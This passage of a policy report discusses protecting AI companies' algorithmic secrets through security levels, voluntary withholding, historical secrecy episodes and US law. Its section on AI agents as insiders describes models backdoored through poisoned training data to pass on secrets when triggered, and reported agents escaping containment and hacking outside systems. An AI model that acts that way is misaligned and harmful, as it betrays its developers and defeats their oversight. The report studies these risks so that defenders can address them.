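The sample of twenty people is small, and only one of them listed AI research as an expertise. Most were security specialists, who are better placed to judge how an attack would go than how a ban on working in two compartments would affect a research team. The scores compare one set of opinions with another, and nobody tested ISL3 by trying to break into a company that had implemented it. The paper describes its framework as preliminary. It doesn't rank the measures within a level, so a company that can afford only half of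 ISL4 has to work out for itself which measures to prioritize.

### The case for locking down

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for protecting algorithmic insights urgently in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that the leading American companies had the security of start-ups, with thousands of people able to see the most important secrets and almost no background checks. He thought insights needed strong protection years before weights did, because companies were already inventing the methods that would later produce AI as capable as people.

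He mainly compared secrecy with American chip export controls, which he guessed made compute about three times as expensive for Chinese companies. Algorithmic efficiency was improving about threefold a year, so he estimated that keeping secrets well for several years would be worth as much as having ten to a hundred times as much compute. He complained that the government was imposing large costs on American investors through chip controls while companies gave away algorithmic secrets that were worth more.

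He wanted security close to what RAND later called ISL5, with vetted researchers working in secure government-style facilities, constant monitoring, and regular test attacks by the National Security Agency. He thought this could work because perhaps only dozens of people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough. He cited quantitative trading firms as evidence that private firms can keep secrets, since they stay profitable even though an employee could reveal their most valuable methods in an hour's conversation. But unlike trading firms, AI companies sell products that rivals can query.

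Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and that they would be years ahead if they kept their secrets. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail theirs by only months. Leaks could explain the small gap, but so could rivals learning from released products and published papers, as DeepSeek at least partly did. The public record doesn't show how much theft contributed.

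In April 2025, Dean made the argument more precise by counting a company as secure against an attacker if it had a 95% chance of losing no more than one kilobyte of the month's ten most valuable algorithmic insights. By this standard, he thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to defeat a leading American company's security. He assumed that a foreign state had compromised about 0.5% of the employees with broad access, roughly the rate of spies among the most important people on the Manhattan Project. He also assumed that the share would reach 1% in 2026, which would mean about 20 spies among roughly 2,000 such employees.

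These assumptions also allow a rough test of compartmentalization. If a company splits the 2,000 people into ten sealed compartments of 200, each compartment has an 87% chance of containing at least one spy, so the foreign state still learns nearly everything. With a hundred compartments of twenty, the chance falls to 18%, and the state gets about a fifth of the secrets. A real intelligence service would do better, because it would target the best compartments instead of placing spies at random. The 1% is also a guess, and at 0.1%, even compartments of 200 would have only an 18% chance of containing a spy.

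Dean expected the leading American company to cut the number of people with privileged access to about 200 during 2027 and then to about 100, as AI took over more of the research. Even so, he thought at least one of the 200 would probably be a spy, and he did not expect protection against the strongest states until 2028.

### What a lockdown would cost the defender

Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different parts of a project, and they learn which approaches failed by talking to people on other teams. Strict compartments prevent much of this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out the ISL5 rule against working in more than one top compartment as especially hard for AI research. Compartments also slow the spread of tacit knowledge inside the company, because they limit whom a newcomer can work with. Researchers who don't want to accept travel bans can move to a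 competitor without them.

Aschenbrenner replies in *Situational Awareness* that the country would still benefit from a security regime that slowed every American company by 10%, because keeping a lead that grows at 90% of its previous speed is better than having everything stolen at once. He admits that a company tightening security alone might be worse off, and calls this a tragedy of the commons. He adds that gradual tightening would hurt less than a sudden crackdown later.

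His comparison assumes that rivals get everything without a lockdown and nothing with one. The simple model of lead time allows a less extreme comparison because it has separate rates for leaks, inference and rediscovery. If a company finds insights at a steady pace, its edge can be measured by how many months' worth of them a rival lacks. When each route has a rate of one a year, stopping all leaks lengthens the lead from four months to six. If that security slows the company's research to 90% of its normal speed, its edge is 5.4 months' worth of insights at the normal pace, compared with four without the security. By this measure, security is worthwhile until it slows research by a third.

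| Situation | Lead before | Lead after | Slowdown at which security stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| All routes at one a year, no more leaks | 4 months | 6 months | 33% |
| All routes at one a year, half as many leaks | 4 months | 4.8 months | 17% |
| Rediscovery three times as fast, no more leaks | 2.4 months | 3 months | 20% |
| Leaks at four a year, other routes at one every two years, no more leaks | 2.4 months | 12 months | 80% |

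The rates are illustrative, as before. Aschenbrenner is right if leaks are the main way rivals catch up, but if they are a minor one, a 10% slowdown cancels much of the gain. RAND's team did not estimate how much any of its security levels would slow research, so that side of the comparison is also unknown.

The calculation also leaves out what the rival discovers on its own. After five years at 90% speed, a company is six months behind where it would otherwise have been. This delay also slows a rival that depends on the company's secrets, but not one with good researchers and its own ideas.

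Protecting an insight is a commons problem when several companies hold it. Suppose four companies hold the same insight and each leaks it once every two years on average. A foreign rival gets it from one of them after an average of six months. If one company stops its leaks, the average wait grows only to eight months, yet that company pays the full cost of its security. Most of the benefit comes when the other three do the same, which probably takes a law or an agreement among the companies.

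### What companies have done

According to Aschenbrenner, Google DeepMind rated its own security in 2024 at level zero on its scale of zero to four. Defending against a state like North Korea would have required level three.

OpenAI tightened its internal security after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and was accused of training it by distillation. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which relays Financial Times reporting, describes "information tenting", under which employees can work only on projects they have clearance for. While OpenAI was developing o1, staff on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI also introduced biometric access controls and kept internal systems offline unless a connection was approved. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) also mentions stricter staff vetting, and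 notes that the original report relied on unnamed people close to the company.

Three months before these changes, Dean had thought it unlikely that American companies would change their office and staff security much before the end of 2026. Tenting resembles the compartments of ISL3, and keeping systems offline resembles part of ISL4. But OpenAI reportedly kept the systems offline to protect weights, and it could have taken both steps while neglecting something more basic, such as departing employees' accounts. Biometric locks also don't prevent distillation, the grievance that reportedly hastened the changes.

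Anthropic put a stricter security standard into effect when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The standard mainly aims to prevent the theft of model weights. A company may reasonably protect its weights better than its algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for the fourth security level for weights and the second for insights.

Outsiders mostly have to rely on AI companies' own claims about their security. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of these companies use public information and public products, which reveal very little about internal security. They propose audits in which independent experts get confidential access and check companies' claims in four areas, one of which is information security. They define four levels of assurance. Current practice reaches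 the lowest at best, and the top two aren't yet feasible, including the one at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

An auditor with deep access is one more person who knows the secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This would work for checking ISL3, but it is harder to see how it would work for ISL5, where even the company's own employees may not know what other compartments do.

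### Breaches from outside

Outsiders broke into AI companies repeatedly in 2026, and the public cases look more like ordinary crime than the state operations Aschenbrenner feared. But states don't announce successful thefts, so public cases are a poor guide to how often states steal secrets.

In September someone offered code from the French AI company Mistral for sale. The company denied a new breach, and *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that the code looked much like material that had leaked in May. If it was the same material, Mistral's security in September could not have prevented the offer, because a copy had already leaked.

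Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, suffered two breaches in October. In the first, a criminal group seeking money stole billing information and digital keys to accounts. The group also reached some partly built AI models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. In the second, attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines and used it to reach the company's development computers. They got into datasets and other AI-related data, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026).

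Both of RAND's warnings about conventional weaknesses apply here. The attackers used stolen credentials and a supplier, and they did not need a state's resources. The case also shows that a company's own security may not determine whether it loses information. Fireworks's customers could have guarded their offices perfectly and still lost whatever they had stored with Fireworks.

### AI agents as insiders

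Since the RAND workshop in May 2025, companies have given AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, much more of their research and programming. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues foresaw part of the problem. An internal coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show an employee information from a compartment they aren't authorized to access. A model trained on the company's secrets may repeat them. An attacker who tampers with the training data could train a model to collect insights and pass them on when it encounters a certain trigger.

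ISL2 limits the use of insights as training data, and ISL4 forbids coding assistants that send code to an outside vendor. The ban burdens small developers more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which can run their own assistants in-house. It also doesn't address agents that work in several compartments. To keep compartments separate, a company would have to give each one its own agents, with separate permissions and no shared memory, and would lose some of the benefit of an assistant that knows the whole project.

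Agents have also left the environments their developers built to contain them. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over what he called unsafe testing, including an intrusion by its agents into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The suit alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped control more than 80 times, according to *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (IBTimes UK, 2026). No court has tested the claim yet. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, August 2026) describes incidents involving AI systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In Meta's case, an outside testing company misconfigured its systems, and a model still in development got onto the internet and hacked a third party.

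None of these accounts describes an agent giving away its developer's training methods. But an agent that can reach the internet without permission can send a kilobyte of text, and one that helps write the training code has access to many of those methods. RAND's experts thought even an amateur could exploit bad configuration, which caused the incident at Meta's testing company without any attacker.

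Agents may also make security easier. If they do more of the research, fewer people need to know the secrets, which is why Dean expected the number of employees with privileged access to fall tenfold. He also expected highly capable AI to monitor the remaining staff, and he thought protection against the strongest states would depend largely on this monitoring. A company that follows this plan has fewer potential human spies, but it has to be sure that the AI systems doing the research and monitoring will not escape.

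## Withholding results from publication by choice

Security protects ideas from people who try to take them, but researchers also give ideas away by publishing them. They can withhold results even when no law requires it, mainly by saying nothing, publishing late, announcing a result without the method behind it, or letting a committee decide paper by paper what to publish.

If a lab publishes a result without its method, rivals still learn that the approach works, as they did when o1 was released. Delaying publication works only if nobody else finds the same thing in the meantime. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a scale of openness for studies of whether AI systems behave as their developers intend. At the top, researchers publish everything. Below that, they can redact the parts that would add to a model's abilities, share material privately with vetted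 scientists, or announce that they are withholding something, explain why, and release it when the risk has fallen. The paper compares this to how drug companies publish the protocols and side effects of their trials but not how they make the drug.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Whether withholding a result makes anyone safer depends on who would use it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that the benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The zone differs for each part of a release. A scientific idea helps strong teams that nearly found it themselves, while finished weights help people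 who can't afford to train a model.

For publication to help defenders, it must also tell them something new, and there must be a remedy they can spread cheaply. Software flaws usually meet these conditions, because a company can write a patch in weeks and send it to every user. But when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. A centrifuge design helps a country enrich uranium but doesn't help it build better shelters against nuclear attack.

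Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI often resembles the locks more than the software. They cite a case in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognize one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

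Computer security specialists have long resisted this kind of reasoning. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, grant that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but object that designers who rely on hiding lose the help of outsiders who would have found the flaws. The usual compromise is to tell the maker about a flaw first and the public later, once there is a fix. The objection is a strong argument for publishing an AI system's failures, but it applies less to a recipe for training a stronger system, which isn't a flaw and has no fix.

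### Testing the argument on an efficiency technique

Shevlane and Dafoe mostly discuss research with an obvious misuse, but many algorithmic insights simply make training cheaper, which helps a hospital and a criminal group equally. In February 2025, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published experiments suggesting that Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's weights during training, needs about half as much compute as the standard rule.

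A paper that makes training cheaper changes who can build a dangerous model. Suppose that a model good enough to help with serious cyberattacks costs $100 million to train, and a new paper cuts this to $50 million. Every group with a budget between those figures, and engineers who can follow the paper, can now build one. These groups are the Goldilocks zone. The large companies and governments that do much of the defending could already afford the model, so they gain less at this threshold. There is also no fix to share, since nobody can patch cheaper training.

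The test therefore favors withholding when a technique brings a dangerous ability within reach of many more groups. But withholding one technique delays them only briefly. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year anyway, a twofold saving equals about seven and a half months of ordinary progress, so the $50 million groups wait at most that long.

Shevlane and Dafoe say that researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what they would want the whole field to do. They reject the argument, reasonable for a single researcher, that one more paper hardly matters. Asking about the whole field changes the answer for efficiency techniques, because ordinary progress consists largely of papers on them. If everyone withheld such papers, outsiders' costs would fall only as fast as chips improved and their own researchers made discoveries.

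The test is still incomplete because Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the general benefits of publishing and structural dangers such as an arms race. For a technique that helps everyone, these factors are most of what matters in deciding whether to publish.

### The physicists who tried to keep fission quiet

Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructs the best-known attempt at voluntary secrecy from letters, cables and interviews. The attempt shows how hard it is to get a whole field to make the same decision.

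In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a neutron could split a uranium atom. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had worried about this since 1933, asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep the work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work, and said he would cable if scientists in New York agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, but didn't mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, Joliot's team assumed that the scientists in New York had dropped the idea, and in March it published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

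The Columbia group had found the same thing and sent its papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed for secrecy again. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to hold the papers.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a complete plan. Scientists would still send papers to journals, to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists promised their support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers.

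Joliot refused to join the pact in the first week of April. According to Weart, he believed in the international fellowship of scientists, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and feared that his team would lose credit and then funding. As far as the French knew, two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind the proposal. The French also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had made the discovery before them, so the secret already seemed lost. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to a letter that the *Physical Review* had received before all the Americans joined the agreement.

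Columbia gave up withholding its results and published them. On 22 April the French reported that each fission released three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart credits that paper with convincing many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it.

### Success in 1940, and what the silence gave away

Szilard then tried to keep results secret one paper at a time. He withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. He also wanted to hide Anderson and Fermi's measurement showing that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons and could therefore be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who handled the group's administration, asked him to keep it quiet. The carbon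 result may have been the most valuable secret of all, because German scientists measured carbon later that year, got the wrong answer, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of.

In June 1940 the *Physical Review* still printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had made neptunium, the step before plutonium, without realizing its relevance to bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin took the opportunity to propose to journal editors that a committee review papers on fission before publication. The committee would let harmless papers through and circulate the rest to a short list of researchers. Breit expected the withheld papers to be printed eventually with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

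Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because France was falling to the German army. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. It also helped that the field was small and that nearly every important American physics paper went through one journal. AI researchers can post papers online themselves, so a similar effort today could not rely on journal editors to hold results back.

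Outsiders noticed the restraint. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" and noted that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it came out once a month instead of twice. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, as the physicist Rudolf Peierls recounts in The New York Review of Books.

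The letter may not have changed anything. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Soviet spies had also obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible, which probably had more influence. Still, Flerov had learned that the American program existed from the absence of papers in a library, which shows how much a field that has always published its results can reveal by stopping.

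Withholding new results also could not remove what was already in print. In the fall of 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of them bomb specialists, set out to deduce from the open literature how the atomic bomb worked and to publish their findings, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*.

### The bird flu papers

The question of whether to withhold results came up again in 2011, and by then there was a committee to consider it. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely spread from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

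The US government, which had helped fund the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. The board could only advise. In December 2011 it recommended, for the first time, that journals print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

The journals were willing to consider withholding the details if health officials and scientists who needed them could still get them. This was hard to arrange, because somebody would have had to decide which laboratories in which countries qualified, and then trust all of them to keep the details secret. American officials also found that freedom-of-information and export laws got in the way. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so flu researchers knew that the result was possible and roughly how he had achieved it. In January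 2012 leading flu laboratories announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, though it lasted a year. In February a World Health Organization meeting favored full publication after a delay.

At the end of March the board read revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's in full, and twelve to six to support publishing Fouchier's. By then its members had heard that ferrets infected through the air did not die of Fouchier's virus, and that the list of mutations could help monitoring teams recognize dangerous strains. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June.

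The attempt to publish the results without the methods ended up delaying publication by about half a year. The board had a practical reason to back down. Monitoring teams need to know the same mutations that an attacker would want to know, so no edited version could help the teams without also helping an attacker. The Szilard group had found it much easier to list a few friendly laboratories.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

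AI's first public experiment with withholding results came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text. OpenAI said it would not release the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

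OpenAI called this "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and its critics also drew on ideas from that field. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, said that researchers needed such tools to guard against them. In August, two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model to show that withholding the original was futile. They estimated its cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe in an interview that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw.

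A competent group could copy GPT-2 because OpenAI had explained the method in a paper and withheld only the trained weights. Withholding them slowed down people without engineers or $50,000 for a few months. The episode is weak evidence about what happens when a company withholds the method, as the leading companies did next.

### What laboratories disclose now

In March 2023 OpenAI published a report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, training data, compute and training method, citing competition and safety. Others were raising both concerns at the time. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, cites a suggestion by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that the field might have to stop publishing openly. It also cites Anthropic's statement that it rarely published work on making models more capable because it didn't want to speed up progress.

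For years Google DeepMind published more papers than any other leading AI company. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former staff, that it now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. A person close to DeepMind said the changes spared researchers from working on papers that would never be approved, and that the company still published hundreds of papers a year.

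Six months is a substantial delay for algorithmic insights. In the simple model of lead time, if each of the three routes brings the idea to a rival at an average rate of once a year, there is a 78% chance that a rival gets it before the embargo ends.

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities score AI developers' disclosure each year with a hundred yes-or-no questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the third round.

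| Edition | Companies scored | Average score out of 100 | Top score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | What companies had already made public |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' own reports, including new disclosures |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Companies' reports, or the researchers' own searches where companies sent none |

The drop in 2025 is not clear evidence of a retreat from disclosure, because Wan and colleagues also rewrote many of the questions that year and some key companies did not send a report. Similarly, the 2024 jump came largely from companies answering questions they had never been asked before. Individual cases are better evidence of a retreat. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company with one of the higher scores, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score halved, and OpenAI's fell by 14 points.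 Companies said least about their training data, their compute, and how people use their models.

Many of the index's questions also concern matters such as data labor, energy use and usage policies, so a company could score well and still keep its best training methods secret. Conversely, open developers can score low. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which Wan and colleagues count among the most influential open developers, average 30 points, while Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI average about 40.

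Yet DeepSeek has disclosed more about how to build a model than any of those four. Its December 2024 report on its V3 model described how it had reduced the cost of training, down to the low-precision arithmetic. The R1 paper followed in January 2025, and in February DeepSeek released code for parts of its training and serving systems. Moonshot's paper on Muon came out the same month. The main thing these companies withhold is their training data, but the methods they publish are enough for a rival with good data of its own.

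### Why one publisher is enough

Suppose ten laboratories discover the same insight and each has a 10% chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one does is 65%. For the insight to have a 90% chance of staying secret, each laboratory's chance of publishing has to be about 1%. The laboratory most willing to publish therefore decides for all ten, even if the other nine think publishing is reckless. Wasil and colleagues describe a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer sets the level of risk for everybody. They add that publishing can't be undone, whereas a laboratory that has kept quiet can still publish later.

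A shared norm against publishing is weak under these conditions because researchers who follow it give up credit, and perhaps a career, for a benefit that the whole world shares and a single defector can destroy. Joliot recognized this in 1939, and Szilard later suggested paying young physicists to make up for the papers they could not publish.

A company with a commercial motive for withholding results doesn't need to trust its rivals to do the same, because it gains from keeping a useful technique secret for as long as they lack it. If a rival publishes that technique, the company loses one secret but has the same reason to keep the others. Trade secret law adds to the incentive. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a trade secret must not be generally known, so a company that publishes its method also gives up legal protection for it.

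For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people, many of them at leading AI companies, about whether companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves. Twelve mentioned competitive advantage as a reason to do so, and six mentioned security or the wish to avoid spreading the capability. The question was about models rather than papers, but companies are probably no more public-spirited about papers.

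The same self-interest leads other companies to publish. A paper can attract investors and recruits, and a developer with fewer chips than the leaders gives up little by releasing a method they may already have. It gains users and a reputation, and it makes the leaders' secrets less valuable. DeepSeek and Moonshot were in roughly this position. The incentive can fade as a company catches up. Alibaba became known for its open models, but in 2025 it did not release the weights of its largest one, Qwen3-Max. A government that hopes for lasting secrecy among its own companies would therefore need foreign challengers to catch up and stop publishing, and it has little reason to want them to catch up.

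### What commercial secrecy leaves out

Companies withhold results that would help a competitor, and these differ from the results that would help an attacker. In 2024, for example, researchers published a cheap way to make open-weight models stop refusing harmful requests. No company loses revenue from a paper like that, so no company has a commercial reason to stop it, and the people best placed to use it are small groups with little money. The same is true of the papers Barnett worries about, on training a model across scattered groups of chips. University researchers don't take part in this withholding at all, because their careers depend on publishing.

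Companies also hide information that defenders could use. The Financial Times reported one DeepMind employee's claim that the company had blocked a paper showing Google's Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than its rivals. Customers could have learned a good deal from such a paper, though it would have revealed little to competitors about how to train a model.

Wasil and colleagues propose that each AI company set up a board that includes safety and security staff to review its papers before publication. They also suggest that companies store withheld findings in private, time-stamped archives so that researchers can later prove they were first. The proposal is close to what Szilard and Breit wanted, and the board would probably catch some dangerous papers that commercial reviewers let through. But the board would work for the company whose papers it judged, and it would have no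 authority over universities or foreign competitors.

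## Secrecy imposed by law on research and technical knowledge

Voluntary restraint fails when one laboratory refuses to join in, but a law can bind that laboratory, at least inside the country that passes it. The United States has several legal tools for keeping technical knowledge secret. Each applies only when something specific happens, such as someone filing a patent application or passing controlled technology to a foreign national. An AI company can invent a better training method, use it and sell the resulting model without triggering most of these tools.

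### Nuclear data that is born secret

In most fields, information becomes secret in the United States when an official classifies it, and officials can classify only information that the government produces, owns or controls. Nuclear weapons are the exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, information about how to design or make them is "restricted data" from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out from library books. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine, under which officials decide only what to release. People who pass on restricted data with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States can go to prison, and the Attorney General can ask a court to stop them beforehand.

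The government has tested the doctrine against a publisher only once. In 1979 the writer Howard Morland worked out how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to print his article, and the department sued. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, quote the government's argument that although the information was public, the article was dangerous because it explained concepts never "heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The judge agreed, with some apprehension, and forbade publication. He reasoned that a hydrogen bomb could destroy life itself, and with it the right to free speech.

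His order lasted about six months. Then the Press Connection, a Wisconsin newspaper, printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case because it no longer had a secret to protect. By suing, the government had also shown publicly that it thought Morland's account was worth suppressing. No higher court ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional.

Leaks are also hard to punish, because a trial may force the government to reveal or confirm more secrets. Officials therefore often handle them through internal discipline, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). Even when a leak involves nuclear data, prosecutors usually rely on laws other than the Atomic Energy Act. Ben-Ami Kadish, arrested in 2008 for passing about 150 documents to an Israeli agent, had shared restricted data on nuclear weapons, but prosecutors did not charge him under the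 Act.

Mark and Scher point out that only nine countries are known to have nuclear weapons and that no outside group is publicly known to have one. This is a good record, but secrecy doesn't fully explain it, because plutonium and enriched uranium are also very hard to get.

The Atomic Energy Act could already affect some AI systems. Zhang and Henderson think that a developer whose chatbot explained how to build a nuclear bomb might be illegally communicating restricted data. The weights of an open model that contained the explanation might be born secret, whereas a closed model with working filters might not be. But a cheaper way to train a model isn't nuclear data, so Congress would have to pass a new law to restrict it in the same way.

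### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies when an inventor asks for a patent. If the head of an interested agency decides that publishing the invention would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order (Patent Office notice, Federal Register, 2025). While the order is in force, the office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent, and the inventor may not disclose the invention. An order lasts a year, but agencies renew most orders annually (Federation of American Scientists, 2017). The government has not released its criteria, so outsiders don't know exactly which kinds of invention it restricts.

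The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the Patent Office's figures for each fiscal year:

| Fiscal year | Orders in effect | New orders | Orders lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

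The Navy and the Air Force requested most of the new secrecy orders in 2024. Agencies lifted more orders that year than in any of the previous four years, but at that rate half the existing orders would still be in force after a century. A video transcript, *Your patent sucks*, gives a total of 6,543 orders for 2025 and reports 18 new orders on private inventors, but these figures are unconfirmed.

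"John Doe" secrecy orders restrict private inventors whose work the government neither paid for nor owns. The Federation of American Scientists (2007) called them a constitutional anomaly because they appear to infringe on private speech, but noted that nobody had successfully challenged them in court. They made up about a tenth of new secrecy orders from 2020 to 2024.

A secrecy order can keep one inventor quiet for decades, which somewhat hinders others who would have built on the work. It doesn't stop a second inventor who never applies for a patent. A company that wants to protect a training method also has little reason to apply, because a patent normally publishes the method. The Act therefore doesn't cover most of the insights that leading AI companies guard.

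### Cryptography, from secrecy orders to the courts

Cryptography, the study of codes, is a closer precedent for AI than the atomic bomb, because it consists of mathematics and software, and by the 1970s researchers outside government were making some of its most important discoveries. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, feared that these discoveries would make those codes harder to break.

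In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that presenting cryptography papers at international meetings might break export law. The following year the government imposed secrecy orders on two private inventions. One was a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other was a voice scrambler by a group that included Carl Nicolai. Both men went to the press, and the government lifted both orders within months.

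The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a committee of researchers and university representatives recommended that authors send cryptography papers to the agency before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, but authors were free to refuse. Davida, who sat on the committee, wrote a dissent. The arrangement had no effect on authors who stayed out of it or worked abroad. By then RSA and the general idea behind it, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, had been in print for several years.

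Under U.S. export controls, the State Department treated encryption software as a weapon, so people needed a license to send it abroad. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, both as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. He sued, and in 1996 a district court ruled that his source code was speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in 1999 but did not extend the ruling to object code, the version that runs on a machine. The court then decided to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the case never became binding precedent. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the Constitution protects source code, but that judges should also consider what the code does when they weigh the government's interest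 in restricting it.

The export rules slowed sales of encryption products even after the ideas behind them had spread. Until the late 1990s, the web browsers that American companies sold abroad had deliberately weakened encryption. The government could inspect products and fine the companies that sold them, but it was much harder to stop people from sharing an algorithm that students were learning in class.

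### Could the government classify AI methods?

Mark and Scher apply *Bernstein* to AI. They think the First Amendment likely protects training algorithms as speech, because people write them in readable code and discuss them. Model weights are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine, and nobody discusses them one by one, so Mark and Scher think weights are more like object code and likely aren't protected. If Mark and Scher are right, the government could more easily restrict a finished model than the method used to build it.

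A classification scheme for AI research would also be a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Under the test that courts take from the case, the government must prove in court that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Classifying a document does not by itself meet this test.

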